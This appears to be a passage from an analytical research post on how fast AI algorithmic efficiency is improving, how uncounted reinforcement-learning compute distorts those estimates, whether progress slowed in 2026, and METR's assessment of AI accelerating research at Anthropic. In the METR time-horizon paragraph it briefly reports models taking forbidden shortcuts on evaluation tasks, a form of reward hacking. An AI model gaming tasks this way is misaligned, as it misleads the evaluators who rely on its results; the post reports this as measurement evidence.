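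Epoch AI calculates that the experiments imply a rate of 2.23× per year at 10^23 FLOP, but notes that the largest runs used less than 10^18 FLOP. The extrapolation therefore spans more than five orders of magnitude.

### Estimates that include reasoning models

*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* covers models released between 2023 and 2025, including their post-training. For each of about a dozen capability levels, it finds the models that reached that level with less compute than any before, and measures how quickly the lowest compute needed fell. The median decline is a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average is about 60. The analysis uses Epoch's compute estimates, so it has the same gaps in RL compute.

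The data leave out o1, which, according to the discussion under the post, would have been the first model at Grok 3's level, plausibly with less compute. Grok 3 is the starting point instead, which makes later models look like a bigger improvement. Removing Grok 3 and one large Llama model lowers the average to 44 and leaves the median at 16. Catching up is also easier than advancing the frontier, since a follower can distill from the leader. The post's overall estimate, which takes other evidence into account, is about 20 times a year, with a range from 2 to 200.

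Anson Ho, the Rosetta Stone study's first author, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. Ho wrote that none of the published estimates fully captures post-training, because there isn't enough public data on its compute to establish a trend. Ho's best guess, counting all training compute, is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. This is the only figure in this section that includes RL by definition, but it is a judgment rather than a calculation, and Ho says it might change from day to day.

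Ho also compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3. The two used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. However, gpt-oss-20b is a small reasoning model that OpenAI may have distilled from a larger one, so the total compute behind it could be well above its own training compute.

| Estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | Treatment of RL compute |
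|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | About 3 | Not needed, because RL doesn't affect the measure |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, as converted by Epoch AI | 2.2 | Not needed, for the same reason |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | About 6 (1 to 50) | Included only where the compute figure happens to cover it |
| *Catch-up algorithmic progress* | 16 to 60 | Same gaps, and no figure for o1 |
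| Ho's judgment, February 2026 | About 10 (2 to 50) | Included in principle, without data |

The estimates that include reasoning models are higher than those from pretraining studies, as one would expect if they count RL compute as progress in methods. However, they also include the effects of better post-training data and distillation, which the pretraining studies leave out, so the gap can't be attributed to RL alone.

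### Judgments by insiders and analysts

Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in capabilities carries weight because AI companies know their own compute. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress for the low training compute of most 2026 Claude models and considers compute insufficient for judging a model's capabilities.

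Public figures allow a rough check. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $30 million to train, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement, its training used about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP at DeepSeek's price for compute. In the discussion of Kaplan's post under backslashN's summary, Vladimir Nesov says the 10^26 FLOP limit probably covers Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8. Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If compute rose from 1.5 × 10^25 to the full 10^26 FLOP, the increase would explain 7 or 8 of those points at the Rosetta Stone slope. So at least half of the gain probably came from something other than total compute, though a different price or slope could change that.

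Some of that remainder may still come from Anthropic moving compute from pretraining to RL without changing the total. Better algorithms also come partly from experiments that use compute, and Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

*My picture of the present in AI* (2026) attributes "perhaps around 60% or 80%" of all AI progress as of April 2026 to algorithmic progress, and the rest to growth in training compute and spending on data. The post offers this as a best guess, without a derivation. The Rosetta Stone study's share is just over half, but it includes better data, which the post counts separately. On the same definition, the two estimates would be further apart.

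People in the industry also repeat a figure of 10 times a year. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses how companies calculate it and gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. From its old scaling curve, it estimates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the gain is about 3.3 times. If it tested the new methods at the old scale of 10^25 FLOP, the gain might be only 2.5 times, because some methods work better in larger runs.

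Davidson's example doesn't mention RL, but its result depends heavily on what counts as training compute. If the 3 × 10^25 FLOP covered only pretraining and RL used as much again, the 3.3-fold gain would shrink to 1.7-fold. The rumoured figure is hard to interpret without knowing which compute the companies count.

### The sixfold estimate with RL compute included

The Rosetta Stone estimate is the easiest to redo, because the paper gives each step. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

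- All the study's compute figures cover pretraining only. If some already include RL, the correction is too large.
- RL compute was negligible at the start of the period and reached either 10% or 100% of pretraining compute by the end.
- A FLOP of RL counts the same as a FLOP of pretraining.
- The capability scores and the slope don't change. Meta released all three Llama families before o1, so reasoning RL should hardly affect the slope.
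- The totals still exclude experiments, teacher models and human work.

Under these assumptions, the slope cancels out. A model that really used twice as much compute as the database shows is half as efficient as it seemed. If the RL grew over several years, the error is spread across them:

corrected yearly gain = measured yearly gain / (1 + RL share)^(1/years)

The last column of the table takes the acceleration into account. In the study's units, frontier capability rose by 0.352 a year before the April 2024 break and by 0.689 a year after it. If pretraining compute grew 4.5-fold a year throughout, it accounted for 0.253 units a year in both periods. That leaves 0.099 units a year for methods before the break and 0.436 after it, so the yearly efficiency gain appears to jump from 1.8-fold to 13-fold.

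| RL compute at the end | RL grows within one year, average pace | RL grows over three years, average pace | RL grows within one year, pace since April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 5.9 | 5.9 | 13 |
| 10% of pretraining | 5.3 | 5.7 | 12 |
| 100% of pretraining | 2.9 | 4.6 | 6.7 |

RL compute equal to 10% of pretraining compute fits Ord's illustration for o3, and 100% fits xAI's chart for Grok 4. Even with RL at 100%, the gain since April 2024 is almost four times the earlier gain of 1.8. On a logarithmic scale, counting RL at 100% removes about a third of the jump, and counting it at 10% removes about a twentieth. The correction is also temporary, because including RL no longer changes the yearly gain once RL stays at a constant share of pretraining.

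Pretraining compute may not have kept growing 4.5-fold a year. Ho thinks capabilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. If so, the uncorrected gain was above 13, and counting RL would remove a smaller part of the jump.

Counting RL and pretraining FLOP equally probably understates the effect of RL. OpenAI's tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 came with a gain of 4.4 ECI points, or 0.185 units. If RL compute rose from 10% to 100% of pretraining compute in a year and had that effect, it would leave 0.251 units to attribute to methods, equivalent to a 4.5-fold gain. Adding RL and pretraining FLOP together for the same increase would leave a 7.4-fold gain. The true gain from methods is probably more than 4.5-fold, because o3 also benefited from better tasks and algorithms.

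Each of these corrections is smaller than the uncertainty about the slope, which makes the original estimate range from 4 to 20 depending on the Llama family used.

### Are better tasks a method or an input?

Ho defines software progress as better algorithms or better data, so a better set of RL tasks counts as progress in methods. Ho suspects that better data accounts for most of the measured gains. One example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. *My picture of the present in AI* instead lists spending on data separately from algorithms.

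Training tasks can reasonably be counted as either methods or inputs, because each one combines an idea with labour. The idea of using a project's own tests to grade bug fixes is free to reuse, so it belongs with methods. The tasks themselves are more like an input, because a developer who buys 20,000 more at $1,000 each spends $20 million and has to pay again for another 20,000. Graders are harder to classify. A grader that stops rejecting correct solutions lets the model learn more from each FLOP, which looks like a better method, but the company may have achieved it by paying experts to check every task.

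Whether tasks count as a method or an input can affect the estimate as much as RL compute does. Suppose a developer used ten times as many good tasks in the year that RL compute caught up with pretraining. If tasks count as a method, the efficiency gain stays at 2.9. If they count as an input with a weight of 10%, the tenfold increase is equivalent to 26% more of every input, and the gain falls to 2.3. A weight of 30% might be fairer if good tasks are scarce. The increase would then be equivalent to doubling every input, and the gain would fall to 1.5.

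The opposite error is to credit compute with gains that came partly from better software. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that it takes a lot of engineering to keep chips equally busy as they get faster and training runs spread over more of them, but an outsider sees only constant utilisation and more FLOP. The effect could be large in RL. DeepSeek's chips ran at only 1 to 2% of peak speed during R1-Zero's training. A developer who raised that to 10% would get 5 to 10 times as much RL compute from the same chips, and the calculation above would count the better software as extra compute.

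## Whether progress slowed once reinforcement learning became a large cost

If RL compute was a large uncounted input, the acceleration it caused should have been temporary, because developers can't keep multiplying RL compute by ten every few months once it costs as much as pretraining. Yet in September 2026 the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) were still rising about as fast as in the first year of reasoning models. This weakens the simplest version of the explanation but doesn't refute it, because other inputs were growing by then and outsiders don't know when the slowdown should have started.

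### The forecasts

In May 2025 Josh You of Epoch AI wrote that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, as it had from o1 to o3, it would catch up with the largest training runs "perhaps within a year". After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as training compute in general, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow too. He added that a shortage of suitable problems could stall RL even earlier.

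Ord made a firmer forecast in October 2025. He wrote that developers might get one more jump beyond GPT-5 from another tenfold increase in RL compute, but that this would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". After that, the main way left to turn compute into better results would be to let models think for longer. Longer thinking also raises benchmark scores, so Ord's forecast doesn't necessarily imply slower gains on benchmarks.

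*METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post, calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable part of compute spending.

None of the forecasts includes a figure for the slowdown on the ECI, but a rough estimate is possible. The record has risen by 14 points a year with reasoning models, compared with 6 with earlier ones. If growth in RL compute caused the whole 8-point difference, a fall in that growth from three tenfold increases a year to 0.6 would cut RL's contribution to 1.6 points a year and the total pace to 7.6. If RL caused half the difference, the pace would drop only to about 11, which would be much harder to detect.

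### The record so far

The best score in Epoch AI's data rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025), and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026).

Progress appeared to stall in the summer of 2026. The best score rose by less than a point between late April and mid-August, to 162.5, which was 2 points below the trend line but still inside its 90% band. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives it 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. The trend line reaches about 165.5 when extended to early September.

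Part of that recovery may come from changes in the scale, because Epoch AI recalculates every score as new results arrive. The score for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 161 to 162 between the two sets of figures. Subtracting a point from GPT-6 Astra's score would still leave it very close to the line.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the newer models Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the lead on the index. The trend line reaches 168 in mid-November, with a band from 164.5 to 174, so both models would be within that band even if they had barely beaten GPT-6 Astra. Hong also gave them and four other models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. High scores on the index evidently don't guarantee good work, but this test can't show whether the models' work is improving faster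 or slower than before.

OpenAI was the first to scale up reasoning RL and should have been among the first to slow down, but its own best score rose by 16 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, or about 14.7 a year. OpenAI's scores are worth checking separately because the overall record could hide a slowdown at one company. If, as nostalgebraist argues, Anthropic sped up a year later than OpenAI, Anthropic's gains might have kept the overall rate of progress steady while OpenAI slowed.

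METR's time horizon estimates can't establish whether progress slowed. On METR's revised tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 3.5 hours. Eleven months later, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, growth of tenfold a year would have brought the horizon to about 29 hours, and growth of threefold a year to about 10. METR estimated the new model's horizon at 11.3 hours without credit for forbidden shortcuts, which suggests that progress had slowed almost to its old pace. Crediting those shortcuts raised the estimate to over 270 hours, which suggests an enormous speed-up. The title of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues describes abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

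### When was the slowdown due?

How much the ECI record counts against the forecasts depends on when RL compute caught up. The table shows what the best score would have been on 10 September 2026 if the pace had dropped from 14 to 7.6 points a year on any one of three dates.

| Start of the slowdown | Expected best score | Gap to GPT-6 Astra's 166 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 158.4 | 7.6 |
| January 2026 | 161.0 | 5.0 |
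| May 2026 | 163.2 | 2.8 |

Epoch's 90% intervals for the best models of 2026 extend about 3 points either way. A slowdown of this size therefore looks very unlikely if it began in 2025, and fairly unlikely if it began in January 2026. Measurement error could still hide one that began in May.

For xAI, August 2025 is a natural date to start looking for a slowdown, because the company's chart for Grok 4 showed RL compute equal to pretraining compute that July. For OpenAI, the date is a guess. If o3 used 10^24 FLOP for RL in April 2025 and that amount kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would have reached 10^26, about the size of the largest runs at that time, between October 2025 and February 2026. But if o1 used only as much RL compute as DeepSeek's R1-Zero, roughly 10^22 FLOP, then o3 used about 10^23, and the date moves to between January and July 2026. Slower growth would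 make it later still, and at DeepSeek, RL's share of cost only doubled in eleven months.

Defenders of the hidden-input account can therefore say that the slowdown has only just begun. That is a fair reply for now, but it will become harder to defend if progress continues at the old pace. A slowdown should put the record about half a point further below the trend each month, so one that began in July 2026 should leave it about 5 points below by April 2027. If the record is still on the trend then, defenders will have to accept a much smaller role for RL or show that something else replaced it.

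The ceiling could also be higher than You assumed. Final training runs use only a small part of a developer's research compute, so a company could move chips from experiments to RL. Total training compute could then grow much more than fourfold annually for a year or two, though RL can't outgrow it forever. Anthropic apparently didn't do this with most of its 2026 models, which Kaplan says used less than 10^26 FLOP each. If Nesov is right that this limit applies to Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8, those models improved at about 15 points a year while staying under it.

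### What else could have kept progress going

Larger pretraining runs are the most obvious candidate. OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling about seven times as fast in February 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Anthropic probably scaled up too. On a test of factual knowledge by the independent firm Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Fable 5 beat the previous leader by 7 points, mostly because it was more accurate. Among open models, accuracy on this test rises with model size, so Fable 5 may well be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models.

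Pretraining compute is an ordinary input that analysts already try to count. If its contribution grew just as RL's faded, the trend in progress would stay linear, and the hidden-input account could still be right about 2024 and 2025. The timing fits OpenAI fairly well, but growth in pretraining doesn't explain the 3-point gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 in late 2025, because GPT-5.2 still had nearly the same pretraining loss as GPT-4.

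The evidence on inference compute is mixed. Claude Fable 5.1 writes about 1.7 times as many tokens as Fable 5 in tests by Artificial Analysis (2026). At Ord's exchange rate, that is worth about as much as tripling RL compute. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra used fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol but scored 6 points higher on the firm's index. It still cost about 60% more per task, because OpenAI charges more for each token. The higher price could reflect a larger model that uses more compute per token, or just a higher profit margin.

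Developers may also have got more out of RL without spending more on it. Running chips at 10% of their peak speed, instead of the 1 to 2% DeepSeek managed for R1-Zero, would amount to nearly one more of the tenfold increases that Ord thought were running out.

RL's gains carry over poorly between fields, so a developer who starts training on a new kind of task, such as office software or web browsing, may again get large gains from a small amount of compute. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra leads in computer use and browsing as well as in science and software engineering. A broad index could keep rising this way for years even as RL's returns fell in every field. People have to build the new tasks, though, so part of this gain also comes from added labour.

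Companies can expand all of these inputs more easily as their revenue grows. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This revenue can pay for more compute, so You's estimate of fourfold growth may be out of date.

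### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

The remaining candidate is AI that helps build better AI. The best outside evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they reviewed test results for released and unreleased models and figures for training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

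Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

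The public ECI record gives a similar result when split at the same month. It rose by about 13 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025 and by about 17 a year from then to GPT-6 Astra, a ratio of 1.3. Splitting it at GPT-5, two months earlier, gave no change in the rate, because the record hardly rose in those two months. An acceleration this small depends too much on the choice of date to support a conclusion.

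METR guesses that AI causes most of Anthropic's current acceleration, perhaps 80%. In a July note, METR (2026) shows how AI could have such an effect. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code, their overall productivity is 8^0.5, or 2.8, times the old level under a standard economic formula. In Tadepalli's equation for software progress, that much extra labour would multiply the rate of progress by about 1.8, close to METR's estimate for Anthropic. But the calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much now as when people wrote the code themselves, which is doubtful.

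Anthropic also has reason to separate AI's contribution to progress from that of compute, because its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that to meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

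RL could explain some of the same acceleration, if nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic started large-scale reasoning RL later than OpenAI. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because agents were still too weak. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, so RL could explain the start of the acceleration, if not all of it.

METR, which unlike other outsiders has seen Anthropic's figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But a shift of compute from pretraining to RL might still explain it, because RL compute could have risen many times over while Anthropic's total training compute grew at its usual rate. METR may have checked this, but the relevant evidence could be among what Anthropic redacted, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations".

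A single increase in model size could also account for part of the apparent acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reader redrew METR's graph with a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models. The pace after the jump was then 1.63 times the earlier pace instead of 1.9 times, which would leave less of the acceleration to attribute to AI or RL.

Even if METR's 80% is right, AI help with research takes compute. Anthropic has to run the models that write its code and carry out its experiments, and the training figures for the new models leave that compute out. By 2026, the growth accounts may therefore have been missing another input, just as RL was becoming too expensive to keep growing at its early pace.
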